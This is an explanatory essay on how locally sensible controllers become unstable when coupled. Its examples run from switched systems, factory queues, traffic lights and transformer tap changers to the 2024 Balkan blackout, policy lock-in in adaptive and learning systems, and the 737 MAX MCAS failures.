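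If the two 2s in the original example become a for setting A and b for setting B, alternating the settings multiplies the error by ab every two steps. A measure of error that falls under both settings exists exactly when ab is below 1. With a = 4 and b = 0.2, for example, setting A still enlarges the error it moves, but the larger of |x| and 4.5|y| falls under both settings, because A turns 4.5|y| into 4|y| and B turns |x| into 0.9|x|. In the original example ab is 4, so no such measure exists.

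The other remedy is a *minimum dwell time*, which makes the controller keep each setting for at least a set number of steps. Two steps are enough in the example. *Stability of Bimodal Planar Switched Linear Systems* (2021) gives the general result that if every setting is stable, a long enough dwell time keeps the switched system stable. Suppose each setting reduces its own measure by 20% a step, and changing from one measure to the other can at most triple the value. Five steps between switches are enough, since 3 × 0.8⁵ is about 0.98, which is less than 1.

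A dwell-time rule, such as requiring a valve to stay open for at least three seconds, needs only a timer. But it prevents the controller from quickly leaving a setting that has become wrong. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) recounts that Morse and Hespanha therefore also developed the *average* dwell time, which permits some quick switches as long as switching is infrequent over the whole run.

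Testing the settings separately can also make a system look less stable than it is. If one setting doubles the error x and quarters the error y at each step, and the other quarters x and doubles y, each is unstable alone, but alternating them halves both errors every two steps.

Switching is now a practical concern for controllers supervised by language models. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey designs in which a language model resets the targets, limits or gains of a much faster controller every few seconds or minutes. They describe these designs as switched systems and call the widespread lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

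Du and Chan offer a template for such a proof. It limits how much damage the language model's mistakes can do, assuming that the loop would withstand disturbances if the model always chose the ideal settings. That assumption needs its own proof because, as settings A and B show, a supervisor could choose a stable setting every time and still make the error grow.

### Two stations with capacity to spare

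Factories can fail in a similar way without any machine being overloaded. In *Dynamic instabilities and stabilization methods in distributed real-time scheduling of manufacturing systems*, Kumar and Seidman (1990) gave examples in which backlogs grow without limit when material flows in a cycle and each machine follows certain local scheduling rules. This can happen even if machines switch between part types instantly. In 1992 Rybko and Stolyar introduced a two-station version with fixed priorities.

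In a toy model of a factory, red jobs visit station 1 and then station 2, while blue jobs visit station 2 and then station 1. One job of each colour arrives per minute. Each job takes 0.1 minutes at its first station and 0.6 minutes at its second. Each station is the first for one colour and the second for the other, so it receives 0.7 minutes of work per minute. Both stations give priority to jobs on their second step, which seems sensible because it gets nearly finished jobs out of the factory.

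Suppose 100 red jobs are waiting at station 1 and there are no others. Station 1 clears this queue in about 11 minutes and sends the jobs on to station 2, which needs 0.6 minutes for each. If station 2 takes T minutes to catch up, it must process the original 100 jobs and the T that arrive in the meantime:

100 + T = T / 0.6, so T = 150.

For those 150 minutes, station 2 does no entry steps, and 150 blue jobs pile up there. The same thing then happens with the colours swapped. Station 1 is busy with blue exit steps for the next 225 minutes, and 225 red jobs pile up. Each queue is one and a half times as long as the one before.

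Station 1 works for only 25 of the first 150 minutes. The blue jobs it could finish are stuck at station 2, waiting for their entry step. While station 2 has red exit steps to do, it does no blue entry steps, so no blue jobs reach station 1 for their exit step. The reverse happens while station 1 has blue exit steps to do. The two kinds of exit step therefore never run at the same time, even though they run on different machines.

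Together they need 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 minutes of work per minute, which is more than one machine could do. *Running in Circles* (2014) describes such a pair as a *virtual station* with its own capacity limit. Every row in the next table has a 70% load at each real station.

| Entry step (minutes) | Exit step (minutes) | Load on the virtual station | Successive queues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 120% | 100, 150, 225 |
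| 0.2 | 0.5 | 100% | 100, 100, 100 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 80% | 100, 67, 44 |

These calculations treat jobs as a continuous fluid, but real jobs arrive one at a time and irregularly. *Spontaneous Resonances and the Coherent States of the Queuing Networks* (2007) reports that Rybko and Stolyar justified this approximation by showing that their random network is stable if and only if the corresponding fluid drains completely from every starting state. Random variation in arrivals creates the initial queue. Perfectly regular arrivals could avoid the problem, because if a red and a blue job always arrived together at empty stations, their exit steps would run at the same time.

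Reversing the priorities also solves the problem. If both stations do entry steps first, station 2 spends a tenth of its time on blue entry steps and can finish 1.5 red jobs a minute. The original backlog of 100 then clears in 200 minutes.

Reducing the load on a network to keep it stable can instead make it unstable. *Running in Circles* cites a 20-node network, constructed by Uriel Feige, that is stable when packets arrive at a rate below 1/3 or above 2/3 but unstable in between. An operator who lowered the rate from 0.7 to 0.6 would therefore destabilise a stable network.

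Researchers still test new methods on the two-station network. *Dynamic Control of a Make-to-Order Manufacturing System under Throughput Time Constraints* (2026) applies a computational scheduling method to it, with both stations 95% loaded and at rates for which a fixed-priority rule can be unstable.

### Traffic lights that control themselves

Lämmer and Helbing (2008), in *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks*, found the same fault in traffic lights. They studied a *clearing* rule, which keeps a light green until its queue has gone. A suitable rule of this kind is both stable and optimal at an isolated junction of two conflicting streams. When they joined two such junctions by streets in both directions and kept the same inflow, the queues grew without limit.

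In the simulation, each junction kept some lights green for streets whose queues had already cleared, while cars that could have used the other junction waited at red. Lämmer and Helbing give two conditions for the instability: the lights follow a clearing rule, and traffic can travel from one junction to another and back, so a junction's past decisions affect its later arrivals. Real road networks always meet the second condition, but many designers had tested their methods only at isolated junctions or on one-way streets.

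Lämmer and Helbing's own controller starts with a rule that minimises waiting at each junction. It gives each street a priority of

vehicles expected to get through / time needed to let them through,

where the time includes the pause before a green light and a penalty for interrupting another street. In their simulation, a lane lets through half a vehicle per second. A one-lane side street can therefore never have a priority above 0.5, however long its queue. A two-lane main street that is already green and still has a queue has a priority of 1.

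This rule, which optimised waiting time at each moment, worked well in light traffic. But it destabilised even a single simulated junction with four streets once traffic used more than about 60% of the junction's capacity, because the side streets got green lights too rarely or too briefly.

The repair is a supervisory rule that takes over when a queue reaches a critical length. The street joins a list, and the junction serves the list in order, until each queue has gone or has used its maximum green time. The critical length falls as the street waits and reaches zero at a fixed limit, so even a street with one car eventually gets a green light. If T is the intended time between green lights for a street, and u is the share of capacity that traffic uses, the condition for stability is

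total switching time ≤ (1 − u) × T.

With four streets, 5 seconds of switching time for each and T = 120 seconds, u can be as high as 0.83. The supervisory rule alone was stable but produced longer queues than a fixed cycle. Combined with the optimising rule, it produced shorter queues than the fixed cycle at every traffic level Lämmer and Helbing tested at this junction. The combined rule also stabilised the two joined junctions at the same inflow that had caused the runaway under the clearing rule.

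In a larger simulated network of 81 junctions, the combination kept queues shorter than a fixed cycle did at inflows of up to 18,700 vehicles an hour. Above that, some junctions had more traffic than they could handle, and neither method could stop the queues from growing.

In a 2010 working paper, Helbing and Lämmer compared the method with an advanced adaptive controller in a simulation of central Dresden that included 13 junctions with traffic lights and 68 pedestrian crossings. Science News' *To tame traffic, go with the flow* reports that waiting time fell by 56% for trams and buses, 36% for pedestrians and 9% for cars and lorries.

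The results come from simulations, and in the 2008 model a full street never blocks the junction behind it. Thunig, Kühnel and Nagel later found that the published algorithm couldn't be applied to real-world scenarios. They extended it to handle short periods of overload, several lanes per signal, minimum green times, and traffic streams that can safely have a green light at the same time.

### Transformers that lower the voltage they try to raise

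Many transformers have an *on-load tap changer*, which adjusts the ratio between the voltage on the grid side and the voltage that customers receive. If customers' voltage is too low, its controller lowers the ratio. This normally raises their voltage, but it also makes their equipment draw more current from the grid, which increases the voltage drop along the line that feeds the transformer.

A toy model shows when the second effect wins. A source with a voltage of 1 feeds a transformer through a line, and the load is a plain resistance. With ratio N, the customers' voltage V satisfies

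V² = N² / (k² + N⁴),

where k is the line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current) divided by the load's resistance. The controller lowers N if V is below 1 and raises it if V is above 1. With k = 0.48, lowering N from 0.85 to 0.8 raises V from 0.98 to exactly 1, as intended.

Suppose one of several parallel lines then fails, which raises k to 0.6.

| Ratio N | Customers' voltage before the failure | Customers' voltage after the failure | Grid-side voltage after the failure | Line current after the failure (normal = 1) |
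|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.912 | 0.730 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 1.02 | 0.904 | 0.633 | 1.03 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.857 | 0.514 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.769 | 0.385 | 1.23 |

After the failure, the customers' voltage is 0.912 at a ratio of 0.8. The controller lowers the ratio, and the voltage rises slightly, to 0.913 at a ratio of about 0.775. This is the *maximum-power point*, where the line delivers the most power it can to this load. In the model, it occurs at N² = k. Below that ratio, each reduction lowers the customers' voltage, and the controller responds by reducing the ratio again.

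No ratio could have restored the target voltage of 1, because the highest voltage the customers can get is 1/√(2k), which is below 1 whenever k is above 0.5. A controller that stopped at 0.8 would have left them with low but steady voltage.

### Two regimes and a tipping threshold

The ratio is a *slow variable*. It changes in small steps over seconds or minutes, while the voltages and currents settle almost at once after each step. A slow variable can move a system past a threshold even if each reading differs only slightly from the one before.

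In the toy model, the column for voltages before the failure shows the threshold. If the ratio is between 0.6 and 0.8, customers' voltage is above 1 and the controller raises the ratio back to 0.8. If the ratio is below 0.6, their voltage is below 1 and the controller lowers the ratio further until the tap changer reaches the end of its range, say at 0.5. The same line, load and controller therefore have two stable regimes, at ratios of 0.8 and 0.5, with a *tipping threshold* between them at 0.6.

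If the failed line comes back when the ratio has fallen to 0.7, customers' voltage jumps to 1.02 and the controller returns the ratio to 0.8. If the line comes back only when the ratio has reached 0.5, their voltage rises to 0.92, which is still too low, so the controller keeps the ratio at 0.5 even though the line is back. A lasting change that does not reverse when its trigger is removed is called a *regime shift*.

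*Hysteresis* means that a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. Here the normal regime lasts while k is at most 0.5, but a transformer stuck at a ratio of 0.5 recovers only if k falls below about 0.433. With the line back in service, an operator could lower k enough by disconnecting a tenth of the load. The controller would then raise the ratio past 0.6, and the operator could reconnect the load.

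The second regime disappears if the tap changer's range stops at 0.65, because every available ratio is then above the threshold. Real tap changers usually have a narrower range than the one in this example. In a real grid, the shift can become irreversible as generators disconnect automatically and motors stall.

### The Balkan blackout of June 2024

All of this contributed to the blackout that hit Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro and part of Croatia on 21 June 2024. *Grid Incident in South-East Europe on 21 June 2024* (2025), the investigation report by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, reconstructs the blackout from measurements. Temperatures were above 40°C in many places, and air conditioning made up 30% to 35% of electricity consumption.

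At 12:09 a high-voltage line in Montenegro short-circuited because vegetation had grown too close. Voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid dropped by up to 5 kilovolts within a second. Tap changers then began to act, and the voltage kept falling until it settled about 14 kilovolts below its earlier level. The operators' software detected no danger. Voltages in the region are usually too high, so the readings looked better than normal.

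At 12:21 vegetation caused a short circuit on another line, between Albania and Greece. In just over half a minute, protective devices disconnected three more lines that were carrying too much current. Each device protected its own equipment but pushed more current onto the remaining lines. All three devices worked correctly, but ENTSO-E considers the cascade avoidable because the settings gave operators no time to respond.

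For the next two minutes, transformers adjusted to raise voltage for customers, which lowered it further on the high-voltage grid. At 12:24 a hydroelectric plant disconnected itself because of the low voltage, and the rest of the collapse took seconds. Bosnia and Herzegovina lost all its demand, Albania 97%, Montenegro 72% and Croatia 26%.

ENTSO-E lists the tap changers as one of seven root causes, so blocking them might not have prevented the blackout. Albania's transformers had no automatic tap changing, and a shortage of voltage-support equipment also contributed. ENTSO-E recommends blocking tap changers during low voltage where the load and local renewable generation make this appropriate.

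Air conditioners respond to low voltage differently from the plain resistance in the toy model. Zanelli, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Tap Changers and Nonlinear Loads on Voltage Stability*, measured nine small air conditioners while lowering their supply voltage. By their fitted formula, a unit at 60% of normal voltage draws about as much power as at full voltage, whereas a resistance would draw only 36% of its full-voltage power. Keeping customers' voltage low therefore relieves the grid much less when most of the load is air conditioning.

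Zanelli and colleagues then put this air-conditioner load into a model with one line and one tap changer. With an ordinary load, all operating points were stable on the high-voltage side of the maximum-power point and unstable on the other side. With air conditioners, both sides had stable and unstable points, so an operator can't assume the grid is stable just because it has not reached the maximum-power point. Lowering the tap changer's ratio also reduced the maximum power the line could deliver, which did not happen with the ordinary load. The model leaves out generators' voltage controls and the way loads recover over time.

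Tap changers can also fail without a weak line. Some voltage regulators switch the side they control when power flows backwards, for instance when solar panels produce more than local customers use. *Comparison between Conventional Load Flow, QSTS Simulation, and Dynamic Simulation* (2023) describes how such a regulator may then try to control the voltage on the main grid side, which it can hardly affect, and so keep changing taps. Engineers call this *runaway*.

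### Whether these are just bad controllers

A sceptic could attribute these failures to design mistakes that a competent engineer would have avoided, such as a poor priority rule or a poorly designed tap controller, rather than to anything special about coupled systems. Most of the repairs are local, which seems to support this view. A timer stops harmful switching, a maximum green time stops junctions from starving one another, and a block on tap changes stops the transformer from making a low voltage worse.

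But an engineer couldn't have identified the bad controllers by examining them one at a time. Alternating setting A, where a = 2, with setting B is harmless if b is below 0.5 but makes the error grow if b is above 0.5. The exit-first rule is harmless if exit steps take 0.4 minutes and harmful if they take 0.6, although each station is 70% loaded in both cases. The tap controller restores the voltage when k is 0.48 and lowers it when k is 0.6. In each case, the outcome depends on a quantity that combines at least two parts of the system, so a specification for one part can't include that quantity without making assumptions about the others.

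Local measurements may not be enough to detect the fault during operation either. The toy transformer could stop as soon as a change of ratio lowered its customers' voltage, which would leave the ratio close to 0.775. In June 2024, however, many transformers were changing taps at about the same time as lines and generators were disconnecting, so a transformer that measured only its own voltage would have had trouble separating the effect of its last tap change from the effects of these other events.

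Coupled systems don't always need a central controller. Lämmer and Helbing's supervisory rule runs separately at each junction. Under the clearing rule, a street may stay red for as long as another queue takes to clear. The supervisory rule limits that wait, and therefore how long one junction can hold back traffic from the next.

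## How an automated controller locks in its own policy

When the transformer was stuck at the wrong ratio, a voltmeter still showed that the voltage was too low. But a controller can also settle on a poor policy while all its measurements look right, because the policy determines which measurements it gets. *Policy lock-in* is a regime shift in which a control policy persists because its effects remove the evidence or the means for changing it.

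### A signal plan that never gets a second trial

In a toy example, a city's signal controller can run one of two timing plans. Under plan A, drivers wait 40 seconds on average. Plan B suits a different pattern of routes, so drivers wait 50 seconds in its first week, while they still use their old routes, and 35 seconds once they have adapted. The gap between the current wait and 35 seconds halves every week.

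| Week on plan B | Delay that week (s) | Average since the trial began (s) | Running total of weekly differences from plan A (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 42.5 | 46.3 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 38.8 | 43.8 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 36.9 | 42.0 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 35.5 | 39.9 | −0.5 |

The controller tries B for one week, records a delay of 50 seconds, and returns to A. It then gets no new data on B, so its estimate for B stays at 50 seconds and it chooses A in every later comparison. Each choice is correct given the evidence, since B was 10 seconds worse that week, but the controller wrongly treats the first week's delay as a fixed property of the plan.

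A three-week trial would be enough if the controller compared only the latest week with A, and a six-week trial if it compared averages. A controller that knew how drivers adapt could also weigh the early loss against the later gain. If it values each week's delay at δ times the previous week's, switching pays when

5/(1 − δ) > 15/(1 − δ/2), which means δ > 0.8.

### Incomplete learning

A controller can get stuck on a poor policy even if nobody adapts to it. If it always picks the option with the best average result so far, it may get an unlucky first result from the better option and never try it again. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) studies a version of this problem with a continuous range of actions. The controller uses *certainty equivalence*, which means it estimates an unknown quantity and then acts as if the estimate were exact.

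In one example, the response is θ times the action, plus noise. The true θ is 2.5, and the controller sets its action to its estimate of θ, minus 1. If the estimate comes close to 1, the action comes close to zero and the response is almost pure noise. The estimate then hardly moves, so the next action is also close to zero. In 20% of 2,000 simulated runs, the estimate settled at 1 and was still there after 30,000 periods.

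*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) proves a stronger result for a controller that has to learn two numbers. A firm's sales are α + βx plus noise, where x is its advertising, and advertising costs x²/2. If α and β are both 10, the best choice is x = 10. Suppose the firm instead believes that α is 26 and β is 8. It then chooses x = 8 and expects sales of 26 + 64 = 90. Actual sales average 10 + 80 = 90, so the firm has no reason to revise its estimates. It earns 58 on average and could earn 60 at x = 10, but by its own estimates it would earn only 56 there.

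Noise keeps changing the firm's estimates, and therefore its advertising. But the firm learns about β only when its advertising departs from its past average, and each change multiplies the size of that departure by a random factor that averages about 1. Repeated multiplication by such factors tends to shrink the departure. For example, factors of 1.5 and 0.5 average 1, but applying both leaves only 75% of the original. Kaji and colleagues prove that the total information stays finite, so for almost every true α and β the firm ends with a wrong estimate of β. In their simulation of 2,000 advertisers whose initial beliefs centred on the truth, 56% ended up underrating advertising and 44% overrating it.

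The proof requires a smooth decision rule that responds to changes in the estimates even when those changes leave the predicted outcome the same. It therefore doesn't cover rules that hold the predicted outcome to a target, as a thermostat does. Some of these rules are very likely to learn the truth, but according to Keskin and Zeevi, Lai and Robbins showed in 1982 that a controller of this type can get stuck at the limit of its permitted actions.

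Planning ahead doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) shows that a firm which values information and experiments optimally still fails to learn β, unless it is infinitely patient. At some point the firm would lose more from further experiments than it would gain. Those experiments may still be worthwhile for others, such as drivers whose delays the controller's objective leaves out.

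### Parameter drift and bursting

Adaptive controllers, which keep re-estimating the process they control, can lose knowledge they once had. Suppose a correction u changes an error x by exactly u, but the controller has to estimate this effect and uses u = −x/estimate. The next error is then

(1 − 1/estimate) × x.

With an estimate of 1, the error vanishes. The corrections become tiny and the measurements are mostly noise, so a small sensor bias can make the estimate wander, which engineers call *parameter drift*. If the estimate drifts to 0.6, the error still shrinks at each step, and an operator would notice nothing. At 0.4, the error changes sign and grows by 50% at each step, so an error of 0.1 exceeds 5 after ten steps.

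In this case the controller does get informative data again, but only from the large swings while the system is unstable. The estimate then returns to about 1, and another quiet period begins. In 1985 the control theorist Brian Anderson traced this pattern, known as *bursting*, to signals that vary too little.

### Increasing returns

Lock-in can occur even when no one holds a false belief. In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled two competing technologies that each become more valuable as more people adopt them. In a toy version of his model, half of all adopters prefer technology A by 10 points, half prefer B by 10, and each adoption adds a point to that technology's value for later adopters. Once one technology leads by 11, even people who would naturally prefer the other choose the leader, so the lead can only grow. Which technology wins depends on the random order in which adopters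 arrive, and it takes 121 adoptions on average to reach this lead.

A signal plan may likewise become more valuable as engineers tune it, staff learn it and drivers plan their journeys around it. More data about an alternative plan wouldn't help then, because the alternative really is worse until enough people have switched to it.

### When retraining settles down

Many systems update their policy by retraining a model on recent data, which the previous model helped shape. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), economists have spent almost a century studying forecasts that affect their own outcomes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) set out the problem for machine learning. It defines a model as *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that appear while it is in use, so retraining on those data does not change it. A *performatively optimal*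 model has the lowest loss after accounting for its own effect on the data.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the standard condition under which repeated retraining converges to a single stable model:

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the data or the model. If the condition or the smoothness and curvature assumptions fail, the theorem does not apply.

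Suppose a controller gives a main road x seconds of green per cycle, and the traffic needs q seconds. Longer greens attract more cars, so q = 20 + 0.5x. The toy cost is

½(x − q)² + 2q,

where the first term penalises a mismatch and the second counts the harm from traffic itself. In this example ε is 0.5 and γ/β is 1, so retraining converges. Each round sets x to the q it last measured, and from 60 seconds the green time goes to 50, 45, 42.5 and eventually 40. At 40 seconds, demand is also 40 and the cost is 80. At 36 seconds, demand is 38 and the cost is only 78. But a controller placed at 36 would measure a need for 38, raise the green time, and climb back to 40. If each extra second of green created 1.2 seconds of extra demand, retraining would never settle.

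Some systems have no stable model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example with an optimal model but no stable one, and notes that sudden jumps in the data are common when people act on whether a prediction crosses a threshold. A traffic forecast could behave like this if drivers avoid a road whenever its predicted chance of a jam is at least 50%. Drivers would stay away after a high forecast and return after a low one, so retraining would alternate between high and low forecasts.

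### Language models and their users

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, apply similar reasoning to people who learn from a language model that in turn learns from them. In their mathematical model, each user repeatedly measures some quantity, combines the measurements with the AI's opinion and reports the result to the AI. The AI treats these reports as independent evidence, although they already contain its own earlier opinion. Both sides therefore count the same evidence repeatedly. The group settles on a false value if

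number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1.

With 100 users, the threshold is crossed if both trust levels exceed 0.1. Above the threshold, each round multiplies the weight of old evidence, while new measurements only add to it, so the earliest errors dominate. Beliefs converged to the truth in 15 simulations with the product at 0.9, and to something false in all 15 with the product at 1.1. Qiu and colleagues note that people usually trust each member of a group less as the group grows, so a large user base doesn't automatically cross the threshold.

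In a simulation, 100 people played by GPT-4.1-Nano discussed four contested topics with an AI authority that formed its views from theirs. After 200 rounds, opinions on each topic had gathered near one end of the scale. The simulation introduced no new evidence, so it could not test whether the group would resist correction.

Qiu and colleagues used real data from WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations held over a year between 167,062 users and older versions of ChatGPT. They measured the diversity of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. By their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three model updates they could test. Over the whole year, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. In a further analysis of the most active 1% of users, diversity fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the declines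 were statistically significant. The researchers don't yet know why the drops occurred. A loss of diversity is also a weaker result than lock-in, which would require beliefs to persist against contrary evidence.

### Reliance, skill and review

Automation can also weaken the skills of the people who might correct it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one direct study of this loss. It covered 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, in which AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. Before their hospitals introduced the software, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the procedures they did without the software. The study was not randomised, so different patients or seasonal changes might explain part of the fall.

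Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after they used such software. The table gives the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
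| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when their unassisted work declined. But the two studies don't clearly conflict. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian confidence interval includes a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, and the Polish interval includes a fall of as little as 11% in the odds of finding an adenoma.

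A 1993 laboratory study by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues also found evidence of reduced vigilance. People supervising consistently reliable automation missed more of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability.

The evidence that whole organisations then cut back their review is weaker and comes mainly from case studies. Basir describes a public agency that introduces a risk score as advice to caseworkers. Agreeing with the score is quicker than questioning it, so overrides become rare and managers move reviewers to other work. The score also influences whom the agency investigates, and those investigations supply the data for the next version. The account is plausible, but he does not measure how often or how fast this happens.

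### Whether lock-in is irreversible

The toy signal controller shows hysteresis, as the transformer did on either side of its tipping threshold. If someone restarts the controller when plan B is running and drivers have already adapted to it, the controller measures 35 seconds and keeps B.

But an official who overrides the controller can run plan B for six weeks, make up the early losses and keep the 35-second delay. For the official, the only obstacle is the temporary loss from switching. If shops and car parks had opened along the routes that plan A favours, so that B now settled at 45 seconds, no trial of B could restore the 35-second delay while those buildings remained.

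An evaluator can distinguish the two cases by holding the alternative in place until outcomes stop changing, but few studies do this. Basir's traffic model treats lock-in as practically irreversible without outside intervention, yet a city can carry out the remedies he lists, such as resetting the policy and recalibrating sensors, at some expense. The Norwegian trial comes closer to a proper test because researchers kept measuring after they removed the software. They found no lasting loss. The present evidence supports high switching costs better than true irreversibility.

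### Remedies and their safety costs

The standard remedy for incomplete learning is exploration, in which the controller sometimes takes an action other than the one it estimates to be best. Each trial has to last long enough for the action's effect to show. If the toy controller ran B in a randomly chosen tenth of weeks, only one trial in a hundred would last the three weeks needed to bring the delay below 40. Most of the others would record 50 again and make the wrong estimate seem better supported.

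At a junction with 10,000 vehicles a day, the first two weeks of a full trial would add about 243 hours of waiting in total. The controller can explore with a safety filter that protects ambulances, but then it learns nothing about the plans the filter blocks. In adaptive control, engineers can limit drift by adding small random variations, called dither, to the controls, but this leaves a small permanent error.

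Keskin and Zeevi propose limiting the controller's memory instead. They prove that using a suitable amount of past data avoids incomplete learning without forced experiments in a fairly general class of fixed and slowly changing environments. For the toy controller, discarding old data would only lead to another one-week trial with the same result. A controller that discards old data may also lose its record of a rare accident, so engineers would need to keep its safety limits separate from the data it discards.

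Scheduled resets have similar weaknesses. Resetting the controller doesn't undo how drivers have adapted to it, and a baseline plan that was safe five years ago may not suit today's traffic.

Holding out a region gives the city evidence that is not a product of its main policy. The city could run B in one district for two months while the rest stayed on A. Drivers who cross the boundary would make the comparison less clear, and the district's residents would bear the risk for everyone else. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel, 2025) reports a related result for AI models trained on their own output. Over ten rounds, dividing the original data among several models gave better long-term performance than relying on one.

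The Norwegian trial gives a rough idea of what is lost when doctors do some medical work without AI. Inexperienced doctors found polyps in about 8 more procedures per hundred while using the software than before they had it. Experienced doctors showed no measurable benefit, so regular unassisted practice would probably do their patients little harm. The Polish study found a decline in this same group.

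Protected override capacity means keeping enough trained staff, with enough authority, to take over from the controller. This keeps it possible to change plans, but doesn't show whether plan B is better. Staff also need practice, and their mistakes while practising can cause delays or accidents. A city could limit that risk by scheduling manual operation for quiet hours, but staff would then get little experience of heavy traffic, when they are most likely to be needed.

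## What three incidents show: the Boeing 737 MAX, the Iberian blackout and San Francisco's robotaxis

Automated systems often rely on people to restore a safety margin between one automatic action and the next. In three incidents between 2018 and 2025, the pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, grid operators in Spain and remote assistants for robotaxis in San Francisco could not do this fast enough. In each case, local rules that seemed adequate for single events acted repeatedly or in an unlucky sequence. None of the incidents was a controlled test, and other faults contributed to each, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from the accumulated effect of the automatic actions.

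### Repeated nose-down commands on the 737 MAX

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines than those on the previous 737 and mounted them higher and further forward. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), this made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow in some unusual manoeuvres, such as the approach to a stall. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which worked only when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. If a sensor then showed a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to push the nose down.

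Each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a set amount from its current position. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But releasing a switch also reset MCAS, and if the angle of attack still read high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. Each command was a reasonable response as long as the reading was correct.

Boeing originally limited each activation to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). At 0.27 degrees per second, a full activation then lasted about nine seconds instead of two.

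Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved just over one degree. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, looked for studies to support the official guidance behind this assumption and found none (*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, 2019). Boeing's records described a simulator test in which a response slower than ten seconds was catastrophic. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the company never gave the FAA this result.

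Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", a less severe class than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It also concluded that several erroneous activations were no worse than one, because it assumed that the crew would re-trim the aircraft after each. (An aircraft in trim holds its attitude without any force on the column.) If pilots re-trim fully every time, each activation starts from the same safe state. The proof of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has the same form.

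The conclusion fails if pilots undo only part of each movement. For example, if every activation moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilots reverse 2 degrees, half a degree remains each time. After eight activations the stabiliser is 4 degrees out of place, although no single movement exceeded the limit. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) puts the setting for level flight at about 5 units, or roughly 5 degrees, from full nose-down. Two full, uncorrected activations would cover that distance.

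In June 2016, a Boeing engineer asked whether a test pilot's trouble with repeated MCAS activations was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". HeraldNet's *After Lion Air crash Boeing upheld its flight control system* reports that Boeing discussed repeated activation with its test pilots that month but left the discussion out of its formal certification papers. Citing the Indonesian investigation, the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Boeing's simulator tests never included this scenario.

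### What the flight recorders showed

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a miscalibrated left sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. Recorded data in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) show that after the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds and the crew trimmed it back up. MCAS later activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each activation, though the last few only partly. All 189 people on board died.

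Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after far fewer activations. The left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right, and MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain reversed only part of this movement and all of a second one, which left the aircraft out of trim. The crew then seem to have switched off the electric trim, which disabled MCAS but left them pulling on the column to stay level. Recorder data show electric trim working again about half a minute before the crash, with two brief nose-up inputs from the pilots. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and the aircraft pitched down and crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

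A limit on the total automatic nose-down movement that the pilots had not yet undone would have exposed the problem. To check that limit, Boeing would have had to simulate whole runs in which the pilots did not fully undo the movement, but its assumption about re-trimming ruled those runs out.

The redesign contains limits of this kind. According to the FAA summary, MCAS can activate only once in each period of high angle of attack and does not reset until the angle has fallen sufficiently. Even if pilots interrupt the activation, MCAS can move the stabiliser by no more than 2.5 degrees in total during that period, or less at higher speeds. A separate limit stops MCAS if the stabiliser goes past a reference position, so that the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone.

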